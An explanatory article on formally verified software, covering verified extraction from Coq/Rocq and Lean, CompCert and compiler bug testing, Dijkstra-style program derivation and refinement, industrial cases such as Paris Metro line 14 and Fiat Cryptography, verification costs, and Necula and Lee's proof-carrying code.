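According to the announcement *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the first guarantee covers only programs that use no axioms, though they may use any kind of function or dependent type to compute their results. The guarantee does not cover CompCert, because it calls several algorithms written in OCaml by declaring them as axioms.

Users must still trust several things. The proof assumes that every program in Coq's type theory terminates, which Coq cannot prove about itself because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The project, now called MetaRocq, relies on the Malfunction and OCaml compilers to produce the executable, and its translation of infinite data structures has not yet been verified. The extractor is also a Coq program, so its developers had to compile it with the old extraction tool before it could compile itself.

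The programs it produces run about as fast as those from ordinary extraction. Of the benchmarks Arends reproduces that were timed with both methods, the four slowest took between 18% less and 35% more time with the tool. Rocq (2026) distributes the tool as a package, which reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026.

### Why the compiler matters

A property proved of a program's source code can fail in the compiled code if the compiler mistranslates the program. CompCert, a C compiler, addresses this with a correctness theorem. As Monniaux and Boulmé word it, if the compiler succeeds on a C program, and that program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code runs with the same observable behaviour. Observable behaviour means the program's interactions with the outside world and whether it ends. Undefined behaviour covers errors, such as following a null pointer, after which the C standard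 allows anything to happen. The theorem gives no guarantee for a program that contains such an error, and CompCert may also refuse to compile a correct program.

Parts of CompCert use unverified code to find a result and verified code to check it. The register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, is unverified OCaml code. Verified code checks each allocation, so a bad one makes compilation fail instead of producing a wrong program.

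In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how much verification helps in practice. They wrote Csmith, a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions, and compares checksums of their final variables. If one compiler's version gives a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably has a bug. The method works only if each program has a single correct result, so the generated programs avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and depend on none of the 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

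Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. For example, the version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that compares 1 with 255, so the function gave 1 as the larger number. Turning off optimisation did not avoid every bug, as 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared without it.

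Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one, the compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ x as false, although x could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but on the real processor the number −44,432 did not fit in a 16-bit field. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program was produced.

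Csmith found wrong-code bugs in the middle of every other compiler it tested, but none in the middle of CompCert, which is verified and contains the compiler's optimisations. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. After that, about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code bugs anywhere in the development version of early 2011.

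This is good evidence that the proof worked, although the comparison was not controlled. Yang and colleagues call this part of their study unstructured, and they stopped testing each commercial compiler after finding a few bugs. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so there were fewer places for bugs to occur. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the tests could not find bugs in how CompCert handles them. Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later wrote that gaining confidence in CompCert requires either checking its formal descriptions of C and the processor or continuing to test it against other compilers.

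CompCert also depends on the earlier steps in the chain, because it is built with Rocq's ordinary extraction and the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé count both as trusted. They know of no extraction bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code, but they point out that CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses the extraction tool, so the tool has had little testing.

### Lean's compiler and SampCert's extractor

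Lean has its own compiler, which translates definitions into C. *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (Dima, 2025) describes how Lean's kernel and compiler process different versions of the same definition. The kernel checks a version in which primitive induction rules replace all recursive calls. The compiler takes the version with recursive calls, erases the proofs, optimises what is left, and adds instructions that count references to each object in memory. These counts allow a program to change an array without copying it when it holds the only reference to that array.

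The compiler also replaces some definitions with faster ones. Like Rocq, Lean defines a natural number as zero or the successor of another natural number, which is convenient for induction. But a compiled program represents small numbers as machine integers and uses a standard library for larger ones. Some replacements have a Lean theorem proving that the new function equals the old one. The basic arithmetic functions are C code, which Lean accepts without proof. A bug in that code could make a running program contradict a theorem about it.

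Dima connected Lean to the later stages of Rocq's verified extraction. On a small set of benchmarks, the resulting programs were about 2.5 times slower than those from Lean's own compiler, with large differences between benchmarks. Lean users who want verified translation after erasure would currently have to accept this slowdown.

SampCert avoids Lean's compiler in another way. Its deployed code comes from an extractor written for it, so users have to trust that extractor instead. The library contains more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and implements differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. The noise has to follow an exact distribution, because attackers have used small errors in floating-point arithmetic to break the privacy of earlier systems. According to a June 2026 talk by Lean's developers, Amazon uses SampCert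 in AWS Clean Rooms, and SampCert's noise generator is more than twice as fast as that of diffprivlib, another privacy library.

An extractor for one library can be much smaller than a compiler for a whole language, and people can read all of it, but a compiler with many users gets more testing. Monniaux and Boulmé make this point about Rocq, where some researchers consider it safer to generate machine code directly than to extract OCaml text. Using OCaml means trusting a lot more code, but a great many programs have exercised that code, while a code generator for a few verified projects has not been tested as widely. The argument also applies to SampCert's extractor, though less strongly, because it only translates source text and can leave the details of the processor to an established compiler.

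### Time, memory and outside code

The theorems about erasure cover the value a program returns, but not how long it takes. `count` and `subtract` have the same type, but one is slower than the other, and extraction preserves that difference. *A Certifying Extraction with Time Bounds from Coq to Call-By-Value λ-Calculus* (Forster and Kunze, 2019) presents an extraction method for simpler Coq functions that also supports proofs about the number of steps. These are steps of an abstract calculus, so converting them to seconds requires a model of the machine.

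The theorems don't limit memory use either. When ordinary extraction keeps Rocq's unary natural numbers, each `S` takes 16 bytes on a 64-bit machine, so the number one billion needs 16 gigabytes. A program that provably terminates may still run out of memory before it finishes. Rocq's library also has binary numbers, which avoid this problem, but programmers have to choose them and often convert between the two kinds.

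Extracted code can also fail when it interacts with unverified code. In Rocq, `div` requires a proof that y ≠ 0. The OCaml version accepts any two numbers, so an OCaml programmer can call it with 5 and 0, and it will run forever. Values supplied by OCaml are just as risky. Monniaux and Boulmé declare a constant in Rocq whose type restricts it to numbers below 10, and leave its value to OCaml. Because extraction erases the restriction, OCaml accepts 11, and the program can then reach cases that its proof had ruled out.

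Some conditions are not even written in the type. A function in Rocq always returns the same output for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return a new number at each call. Monniaux and Boulmé show a program that calls such a function twice and compares the results, which can be proved equal in Rocq but differ when the program runs.

Arends gives an example, from the work of Forster and colleagues, of an extracted program that can crash. The program receives a function f that returns true or false, and calls it twice. The first result determines whether the program creates a function or the number 0, and the second determines whether it treats what it created as a function. If f returns false and then true, the program tries to run 0 as code and crashes. OCaml's type checker does not catch the mistake, because f has the right type and `Obj.magic` has disabled the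 check inside the extracted program.

The second theorem of Forster and colleagues rules out such crashes when only first-order data passes between the two sides. Programmers can therefore avoid them by letting outside code call only those functions that take plain data and work for every input. One such function could return an error when y is 0. Letouzey also gives a version of division that always stops, because it uses a counter that starts at x and goes down by one at each subtraction. This version returns 5 for 5 divided by 0, without alerting the caller to the problem.

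## Deriving a program from its specification step by step

Extraction gives the programmer whatever program the proof contains, which may be too slow to use, as the Nijmegen researchers found with their polynomial roots. In an older form of correct-by-construction programming, the programmer writes the code directly in small steps and proves each step before taking the next. Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*, contrast this with post-hoc verification, which means writing the whole program first and then trying to prove it correct. They argue that the structure of such programs often makes them hard to prove correct, and that working in steps reveals errors earlier.

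### Working backwards from the result

To work this way, one has to calculate what must be true before an instruction so that the desired result is true after it. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced the weakest precondition for this purpose. The weakest precondition wp(S, R) is true of exactly those starting states from which program S is certain to stop with R true. This is a stronger guarantee than Hoare's, which covers only runs that finish. The rules for assignment, sequence and conditional are:

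```
wp(x := E, R)              = R with every x replaced by E
wp(S; T, R)                = wp(S, wp(T, R))
wp(if B then S else T, R)  = (B implies wp(S, R)) and
                             (not B implies wp(T, R))
```

Suppose we want y = 10 after `x := x + 1; y := 2 × x`. Starting from the end, we replace y with 2 × x and get 2 × x = 10, which means x = 5. We then replace x with x + 1 and get x + 1 = 5, so x has to be 4 at the start.

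Dijkstra used this calculation to find programs as well as to check them. Suppose m should become the larger of x and y. The postcondition R is that m equals x or y, m ≥ x and m ≥ y. An obvious instruction to try is m := x. Its weakest precondition is that x equals x or y, x ≥ x and x ≥ y, which simplifies to x ≥ y. So m := x is right exactly when x ≥ y, and we can use that condition as the test in front of it. The same calculation for m := y gives y ≥ x. At least one of these tests always succeeds, so the program is complete:

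```
if x ≥ y → m := x
[] y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

In Dijkstra's notation, the computer may run any branch whose test succeeds. When x = y, both tests succeed, and either branch gives the right answer.

Simple substitution does not work for a loop, because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The programmer has to supply an invariant P and an integer measure t. Whenever P and the loop's test B are both true, t must be non-negative, and the body must keep P true and lower t by at least 1. If P is true at the start, the loop stops with P true and B false. It cannot run forever, because t would eventually fall below zero. For Hoare's division loop, the invariant is x = r + y × q and the measure is r, which decreases on every pass only if y > 0.

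Dijkstra called these rules a calculus, as in "integral calculus". Applying them successfully gives a correct program, but they are not an algorithm for finding one. He thought writing conditionals had become fairly routine, while writing loops still required "the invention" of an invariant and a measure.

### Refinement

To develop a program in steps, we also need to write down programs that are only partly finished. Morgan (1988), in *The specification statement*, added specifications to Dijkstra's language as if they were instructions. The statement `x : [P, Q]` means "change only x, and if P is true now, make Q true". It has a weakest precondition like any other instruction:

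```
wp(x : [P, Q], R) = P and (for every x, Q implies R)
```

Refinement can then be defined for specifications, finished programs and mixtures of the two. Program T refines program S if, for every postcondition R, wp(S, R) implies wp(T, R). This means T achieves everything a user could rely on S to achieve. For example, `x := 2` refines `x : [true, 1 ≤ x ≤ 3]`, because a user of the specification must be ready for 1, 2 or 3. Marsh (1999), in *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, credits this approach, the refinement calculus, to Ralph-Johan Back in 1978 and to Morgan and Joseph Morris in the 1980s.

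One can also define refinement with sets. The possible results of `x := 2` are a subset of those the specification allows. In *Meanings as programs*, Meyer and Weber (2025) rebuild the theory of programming from elementary set theory. They use the subset relation to define both correctness and refinement, and prove their theorems mechanically.

If T refines S and U refines T, then U refines S. Refining one part of a program also refines the whole, so the programmer can work on each part separately. When no specification statements remain, the finished program meets the original specification.

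### An integer square root

The integer square root of n is the largest whole number whose square is at most n. For 10 it is 3, because 3² = 9 and 4² = 16. With all variables ranging over whole numbers from 0 upwards, the specification is

```
a : [true, a² ≤ n < (a + 1)²]
```

It is hard to satisfy both inequalities at once, because changing a affects both. So we introduce a second variable b in place of a + 1, and require the two to be equal at the end:

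```
a, b : [true, a² ≤ n < b² and b = a + 1]
```

This refines the original specification, because its postcondition implies the original one. We can make the part a² ≤ n < b² true first and then keep it true while bringing a and b together. It becomes the invariant, and the program splits into two parts:

```
a, b : [true, a² ≤ n < b²];
a, b : [a² ≤ n < b², a² ≤ n < b² and b = a + 1]
```

We try initializing the variables with a := 0 and b := n + 1. Substituting these values into the invariant gives 0 ≤ n < (n + 1)², which is true for every n.

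The remaining part becomes a loop that runs while b ≠ a + 1. Its measure is b − a, the length of the interval that contains the answer. The invariant implies that a < b, so each time the loop body starts, b is at least a + 2 and there is a whole number between a and b. We choose the midpoint, m = (a + b) div 2, where `div` drops any remainder.

Moving either end of the interval to m makes it shorter. To find out when we may move a, we calculate the weakest precondition of a := m for the invariant, which is m² ≤ n < b². The invariant already includes n < b², so we only need to test whether m² ≤ n. For b := m, the same calculation leaves n < m². One of these is always true, and the program is finished:

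```
a := 0;  b := n + 1;
while b ≠ a + 1 do
  m := (a + b) div 2;
  if m² ≤ n then a := m else b := m
```

For n = 10 the loop runs four times:

```
 a    b    m    m²    next step
 0   11    5    25    25 > 10, so b := 5
 0    5    2     4     4 ≤ 10, so a := 2
 2    5    3     9     9 ≤ 10, so a := 3
 3    5    4    16    16 > 10, so b := 4
 3    4               b = a + 1, so stop
```

The result is a = 3. The proof holds for any m inside the interval, not just the middle. We could choose m = a + 1, but then the program would try 1, 2, 3 and so on. For n equal to a trillion, that takes about a million passes, while halving takes about 40.

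The derivation assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large. If the computer keeps only the last 64 bits of each result, the program fails for n = 2³³. The first m is 2³², its square is 2⁶⁴, and the computer stores that as 0. Since 0 ≤ n, the program sets a to 2³², which is far too large. Starting b at 2³² instead of n + 1 prevents this. The invariant is still true at the start, because every 64-bit number is less than 2⁶⁴. Since m now stays below 2³², its square always fits. A programmer who included the machine's limits in the specification would have found this problem during the derivation.

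### The same derivation with types

In a language with dependent types, we can put the invariant into the type of a function and let the type checker enforce it. The loop becomes a recursive function that takes the two halves of the invariant as arguments:

```
search : Π n : N. Π a : N. Π b : N. (a² ≤ n) → (n < b²)
         → Σ r : N. (r² ≤ n) × (n < (r + 1)²)
```

We start the search by calling it with a = 0 and b = n + 1 and supplying a short proof of each half of the invariant for those values.

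The programmer can leave holes in the definition and fill them in later, much as one refines a specification statement. In Agda and Idris, one writes a question mark for a missing piece, and the editor displays its type and everything available for building it. If we have written the case b = a + 1 as `(a, ?)`, the display looks roughly like this:

```
p : a² ≤ n
q : n < b²
e : b = a + 1
------------------------------
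? : (a² ≤ n) × (n < (a + 1)²)
```

The missing piece is a pair whose left half is p and whose right half is q with b replaced by a + 1. In the other case, the program compares m² with n and calls itself with a new interval. If the programmer mixed up the branches and moved a to m when n < m², they would need a proof of m² ≤ n to fill the hole. No such proof exists, so they would notice the mistake while still writing the function. As with `subtract`, the programmer also has to prove that the recursion ends, here by showing that b − a decreases.

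Lean similarly displays the conditions that remain to be proved. F* instead passes these conditions to an automatic solver, so the programmer may never see the easy ones. The programmer Adam Langley notes in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) that the solver can run for hours on harder conditions, and that experienced users write their programs to suit what it can handle.

### A decompressor in Lean

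Langley's own example is a Lean program, written in July 2026, that decompresses files in the Zstandard format. It reads them with a function of this type:

```
readExact (st : Stream) (n : Nat) : IO {ba : ByteArray // ba.size = n}
```

If the read succeeds, it returns a byte array and a proof that the array's length is n. Some blocks in a Zstandard file contain a single byte that the decoder repeats many times. To get that byte, the program takes entry 0 of the array, which would be an error if the array were empty. In C, reading past the end of an array has undefined behaviour, and many newer languages check the length at run time. In Langley's program, Lean's automation instead proves that entry 0 exists. The proof uses the type of `readExact`, which guarantees that the array is as long as the size given in the block's header, and a one-line theorem that this size is 1 for blocks of this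 kind.

A harder proof concerns the tables that Zstandard uses to decode symbols. Each row of a table is a state with a symbol, a number of bits to read and a base number. The decoder outputs the symbol, reads the bits and adds them to the base number to get the next state. In Langley's illustration there are 16 states, and the symbol B has five of them:

```
state       11     15     2      5      8
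bits        1      1      2      2      2
next state  0–1    2–3    4–7    8–11   12–15
```

Together, the five ranges cover every state from 0 to 15 exactly once. The encoder relies on this because it works backwards from the end of the data. For each possible next state, exactly one of B's states can lead to it.

Zstandard's published description gives a procedure for building a table from the symbols' probabilities, with three sample tables for testing. Langley wrote the procedure in Lean and had language models prove that every table it can produce has the right number of states, with as many for each symbol as its probability requires. The same theorem establishes that the decoder always reaches a state that exists, whatever bits it reads, and that for any symbol with a non-zero probability and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

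Several models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 subscription's monthly quota. They first had to rewrite part of the table-building code, because Langley had written it in an imperative style that is harder to prove things about. Langley confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The decoder is about ten times slower than the standard `zstd` program. The theorem covers only the tables, so it doesn't show that the decoder restores files correctly. The project that inspired the decoder, lean-zip, includes a compressor and a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

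Langley's decoder combines two ways of attaching a proof to code. The type of `readExact` includes the array's length, so every caller receives the proof automatically, and no version of the function without it would pass the type checker. The theorem about tables is separate from the function that builds them. A programmer can add such theorems to working code at any time without changing the function's type. A proof inside a type is harder to change, because a new condition also affects the types of other functions that use it. Langley warns that very strong types can make small changes spread through a program in this way.

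### Trains and browsers

The best-known industrial use of refinement is the software that drives the trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998 as the city's first driverless line. Its developers used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract model of the system and refine it until it is detailed enough to translate into code. At each step, software generates the formulas that must be true for the refinement to be correct. It proves most automatically, and people prove the rest. The engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. After the proofs, functional testing found no bugs.

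CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an official of the metro operator who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which develops the main tool for the B method, adds that the system was still reliable more than 25 years later. As a vendor, CLEARSY has an interest in reporting this, and nobody built a second version with ordinary methods for comparison. Still, it is remarkable that tests found no bugs in 86,000 lines of new code.

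Fiat Cryptography, a project at MIT, derives code for the arithmetic that browsers use to set up encrypted connections. The numbers are about 256 bits long, so programmers have to split them into parts that fit in a processor's registers. The best way to split them depends on the processor and on the prime number the calculation divides by, and experts used to write separate code for each combination. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020) wrote general versions of the experts' methods in Coq and proved each one correct for all primes and all ways of splitting.

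They illustrate the method with multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, where only the remainder after division by that prime matters. A number s consists of three parts, s₀ + 2⁴³s₁ + 2⁸⁵s₂, and t has the same form. Multiplying them out gives nine products, some of which are multiples of 2¹²⁷ or 2¹⁷⁰. Since 2¹²⁷ leaves remainder 1, the program can treat 2¹²⁷ as 1 and 2¹⁷⁰ as 2⁴³. The result again has three parts:

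```
       (s₀t₀ + 2s₁t₂ + 2s₂t₁)
+ 2⁴³ × (s₀t₁ + s₁t₀ + s₂t₂)
+ 2⁸⁵ × (s₀t₂ + 2s₁t₁ + s₂t₀)
```

This avoids division, which is slow. Once the user has chosen a prime and a word size, a compiler written and verified in Coq replaces the general program's lists and loops with a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. It then calculates each variable's largest possible value and gives the variable enough bits to hold it. For example, if two numbers can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can be 2³², which is too large for 32 bits, so the compiler uses 64. Finally, the software prints the program as C. Users have to trust Coq's proof checker, the short program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

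In a benchmark on the widely used Curve25519, the derived code took about 152,000 processor cycles, compared with about 169,000 for the best handwritten C code and about 121,000 for the fastest assembly code. Google put the derived code into BoringSSL, the cryptographic library used by Chrome and Android. Erbsen and colleagues estimated in 2020, based on Chrome's market share, that the code handled about half of all HTTPS connections that browsers opened worldwide. *Formalization of security*, a 2026 survey, describes a later project that narrows the gap with assembly by searching for faster machine code and using a verified checker to confirm that it is equivalent.

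Not all of BoringSSL's verified arithmetic is derived. *GCD* (2026) points out that BoringSSL's extended GCD algorithm, which finds greatest common divisors, is handwritten C. Researchers translated it into Fiat Cryptography and proved the translation correct, but nothing formally links the two versions. If someone introduced a mistake into the C code, the proof would still hold for the translation, and the mistake might go unnoticed. This cannot happen with derived code as long as people change the source and regenerate the C.

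### What each approach costs

Figures from railway projects suggest that derivation doesn't take too much work, at least for that kind of software. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a mailing-list post, gives the effort for the train control system of New York's Canarsie line, whose on-board software alone is larger than all the safety-critical software of line 14. Formalising the requirements, which meant deciding exactly what the software should do, took 28 of the 55 person-months. Refinement, proofs by hand and functional testing took 9 each, so proving took about a sixth of the total. In another B project, with 158,000 lines of Ada, only 3.3% of the 43,610 proofs needed human help, which took 4.6 person-months.

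When a program is designed separately from its proof, the proof can take far more work than the program, as it did for the seL4 operating-system kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, a ratio of more than 9 to 1. About 9 of the 20.5 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and without them the ratio is about 5 to 1. Proving that an intermediate version of the kernel, written in Haskell, refines the abstract specification took the most effort, 80% of which went into invariants.

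The seL4 kernel and proof teams worked in parallel, and the design changed when the proof revealed mistakes. But people wrote the specification, the Haskell version and the C code separately, and then had to prove that the three matched. A kernel is also harder to verify than most programs, because it manipulates memory directly and almost every operation can affect every invariant. The difference between 9 person-months and 20 person-years therefore reflects the kind of software as well as the method.

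Even so, Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code, below their rule of thumb of $1,000 for software with a lower level of certification. A blog post from the seL4 team, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), adds that the verified kernel cost only two to three times as much as a comparable unverified one. Members of the team later turned to derivation. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) proposes generating code and proof together so that verification can scale to applications.

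The objection that derivation is too rigid is stronger. Runge and colleagues, who develop such methods, concede that the classic rules make the programmer add one assignment, conditional or loop at a time, and that the approach needs special tools. In one of their alternatives, the programmer can fill a gap in the program with a whole block of ordinary code and prove it correct in one step. Dijkstra did not suggest using his calculus to develop every program.

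Generated code is particularly hard to introduce into existing products. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that engineers distrust such code because they fear their teams will be unable to maintain it. For SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, the researchers instead verified code as programmers had written it. Their tools translate Rust programs into Lean functions, and AI agents prove that these functions meet the published standards. The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean.

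One bug they found was in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that SymCrypt does not yet include. A function that compares two arrays should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned 255 for some unequal arrays. As a result, the program could return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the input. A programmer deriving the function from its specification could not have completed the proof with the wrong shift, but proving the code correct after it was written also revealed the mistake.

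Ho and colleagues estimate that verification now costs a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms. Their estimate seems to count only model usage fees, while the figure for seL4 is mostly salaries. Early in the project, they took about six months to verify one component of an encryption algorithm. An agent now needs about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify an additional algorithm. They do not treat this comparison as a measure of productivity, since both the models and their own tools improved in the meantime.

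Proofs also need maintenance, whichever way people produce them. One change to seL4 affected less than 5% of its code, but re-verification took about a person-year. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old program in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The program had not changed, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proofs. Ochem, who works for the company that sells SPARK, expected the repair to take several days. An AI agent did it in about an hour, most of which was spent running the prover.

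## How proof-carrying code turns a safety policy into a formula

In 1996 Necula and Lee asked how an operating-system kernel could safely run machine code from an untrusted source. For example, a network monitor needs only a few of the packets that reach a computer, and running a small filter inside the kernel is faster than copying every packet to the monitor. But the filter then shares the kernel's memory, where one bad write could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it.

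The kernel's designers could have it interpret the filter and check each memory access, or add checks to the machine code, but both slow down every run. They could also accept only programs in a safe language from a compiler they trust, which excludes hand-tuned machine code. In PCC, all the checking happens once, before the code first runs:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes the code, computes from it a formula whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy, and proves the formula.
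3. The producer sends the code with the proof.
4. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of that formula.
5. If the proof passes, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The consumer has to compute the formula for itself. If it accepted the producer's version, a hostile producer could send dangerous code with a valid proof of a trivial formula such as 1 = 1.

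### The three parts of a policy

A safety policy consists of a verification-condition generator, a set of proof rules and a precondition. The generator computes the formula, which Necula and Lee call the safety predicate. The proof rules are the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use. The precondition describes what the consumer guarantees when it starts the code, such as which register holds the address of the data. A policy can also include a postcondition.

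In Necula and Lee's main example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry has two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code in the kernel that reads both words of its own entry, and that changes the data word if the tag is not 0. The kernel starts this code with the address of the tag in register r0. The precondition is

```
r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0
and readable(r0)
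and readable(r0 ⊕ 8)
and (sel(m, r0) ≠ 0 implies writable(r0 ⊕ 8))
```

Here ⊕ is addition on 64-bit registers, which wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, and ⊖ is the matching subtraction. The expression sel(m, a) is the contents of address a in memory m. The first line means that r0 is a whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, as every real register value is. The last line makes the data word writable if the tag is not 0. The precondition does not allow the code to write to the tag, or to read or write another process's entry.

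The policy for packet filters similarly allows a filter to read the packet and use 16 bytes of scratch memory, and guarantees that the two don't overlap and that the packet is at least 64 bytes long. A filter can therefore read the first 64 bytes without checking the length. When Necula and Lee wrote the same filters in the safe language Modula-3, they could not express this guarantee in the language's types, so the compiler left in unnecessary checks.

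### A machine that gets stuck

Necula and Lee define safety with an abstract version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. It executes instructions as the Alpha does, except that it tests whether readable(a) is true before loading a word from address a, and whether writable(a) is true before storing one there. If a test fails, the machine has no rule for what to do next, so it gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck on this machine.

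The real Alpha makes no such tests. A program with a safety proof doesn't need them, because the proof establishes that every test would succeed. The real and abstract machines therefore behave identically on that program. The abstract machine leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, which Necula and Lee considered irrelevant to these programs. The consumer has to trust that judgement, along with the rest of the machine's description.

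### The generator's rules

The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For each instruction, it produces a formula that must be true just before that instruction for the rest of the run to be safe. In the rules below, s and d are registers, n is a constant, and N is the formula for the next instruction:

```
d := s ⊕ n          N with every d replaced by s ⊕ n

d := Mem[s ⊕ n]     readable(s ⊕ n) and
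                    (N with every d replaced by sel(m, s ⊕ n))

Mem[d ⊕ n] := s     writable(d ⊕ n) and
                    (N with every m replaced by upd(m, d ⊕ n, s))

if s = 0 jump to L  (s = 0 implies the formula for L) and
                    (s ≠ 0 implies N)

return              the postcondition
```

The rule for addition is Dijkstra's rule for assignment. The rule for a load makes a similar substitution and adds the abstract machine's test as a condition. In the rule for a store, upd(m, a, v) means memory m after v is written to address a. The rule for a branch includes both paths, so one formula covers every way the program could run.

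The safety predicate is the statement that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies the formula for the first instruction.

### Seven instructions, from last to first

Necula and Lee apply these rules to a program that adds 1 to the data word if the process may change it:

```
1   r1 := r0 ⊕ 8          address of the data word
2   r0 := Mem[r0 ⊕ 8]     the data word
3   r2 := Mem[r1 ⊖ 8]     the tag
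4   r0 := r0 ⊕ 1          add 1 to the data
5   if r2 = 0 jump to 7   skip the write if the tag is 0
6   Mem[r1] := r0         write the data back
7   return
```

They made the program awkward on purpose, to show that low-level optimizations cause no trouble. It stores the data word in r0, over the address that the precondition describes. It also loads and increments the data before testing whether it may write the result, and it finds the tag by going 8 bytes forward and then 8 back. The generator produces these formulas, after a few simplifications:

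```
7   true
6   writable(r1)
5   r2 ≠ 0 implies writable(r1)
4   r2 ≠ 0 implies writable(r1)
3   readable(r1 ⊖ 8)
    and (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 implies writable(r1))
2   readable(r0 ⊕ 8) and readable(r1 ⊖ 8)
    and (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 implies writable(r1))
1   readable(r0 ⊕ 8) and readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8)
    and (sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 implies writable(r0 ⊕ 8))
```

The policy has no postcondition, so the formula for instruction 7 is "true". Instruction 6 writes to address r1, which must be writable. Instruction 5 jumps to 7, where nothing more is required, if r2 is 0 and otherwise continues to 6, so r1 must be writable only if r2 is not 0. Instruction 4 changes r0, which doesn't appear in the formula, so the formula stays the same. Instruction 3 loads r2 from address r1 ⊖ 8, so that address must be readable, and its contents replace r2 in the formula. Instruction 2 is also a load and adds the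 condition that the address it loads from must be readable. Instruction 1 sets r1 to r0 ⊕ 8, so r0 ⊕ 8 replaces r1 throughout the formula.

We now have to prove the three parts of the last formula from the precondition. The first, readable(r0 ⊕ 8), is already in the precondition. The second would be too if we could replace r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 with r0, and the policy includes a proof rule for this purpose:

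```
e₁ ⊕ e₂ ⊖ e₂ = e₁,   if e₁ mod 2⁶⁴ = e₁
```

The equation is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but here it requires e₁ to be a valid register value, because e₁ can be any whole number in the logic. If e₁ were 2⁶⁴, then e₁ ⊕ 0 ⊖ 0 would be 0. Without the condition, the rule would prove that 0 = 2⁶⁴, and a false equation can be used to prove any program safe. The precondition's first line supplies the condition for r0, so r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0 and the second part follows from readable(r0).

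For the third part, we assume that sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) is not 0. By the same equation, sel(m, r0) is not 0, so the tag is not 0. The precondition's last line then gives writable(r0 ⊕ 8), which completes the proof. Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover found this proof automatically.

If the programmer had forgotten instruction 5, the third part would have been writable(r0 ⊕ 8) with no condition. The precondition doesn't imply this, since the tag may be 0, so the producer would have had no proof to send.

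### What the safety theorem covers

Necula and Lee prove a theorem about any program whose safety predicate can be proved with the policy's rules. If the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, every state the abstract machine reaches either has a next step or is at a return instruction with the postcondition true. The machine therefore never gets stuck, so the program never makes a forbidden read or write.

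The theorem assumes that the consumer does what the policy requires of it. If a bug in the kernel put the wrong address in r0, the program would overwrite someone else's data, and its proof would still be valid. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a program ends, because a machine that runs forever always has a next step. Packet filters do end, because their policy allows only forward jumps.

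Necula and Lee proved their theorem on paper. Klein, Nanz and colleagues later used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a generator sound. Their generator makes few assumptions about the programming language or the policy, and they demonstrated it with a policy that forbids arithmetic overflow.

### Altered code and altered proofs

Someone could change the code or the proof on its way to the consumer. For example, an attacker might alter instruction 6 to write 8 bytes further on, past the end of the process's own entry. The consumer's generator would then produce the condition writable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊕ 8). The attached proof does not establish this condition, so the consumer would reject the program. The attacker could not write a valid new proof either, because the precondition does not allow a write to that address.

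If the attacker changes only the proof, the new proof is usually invalid or proves some other formula, so the consumer rejects it. It could also be another valid proof of the right formula, which does no harm.

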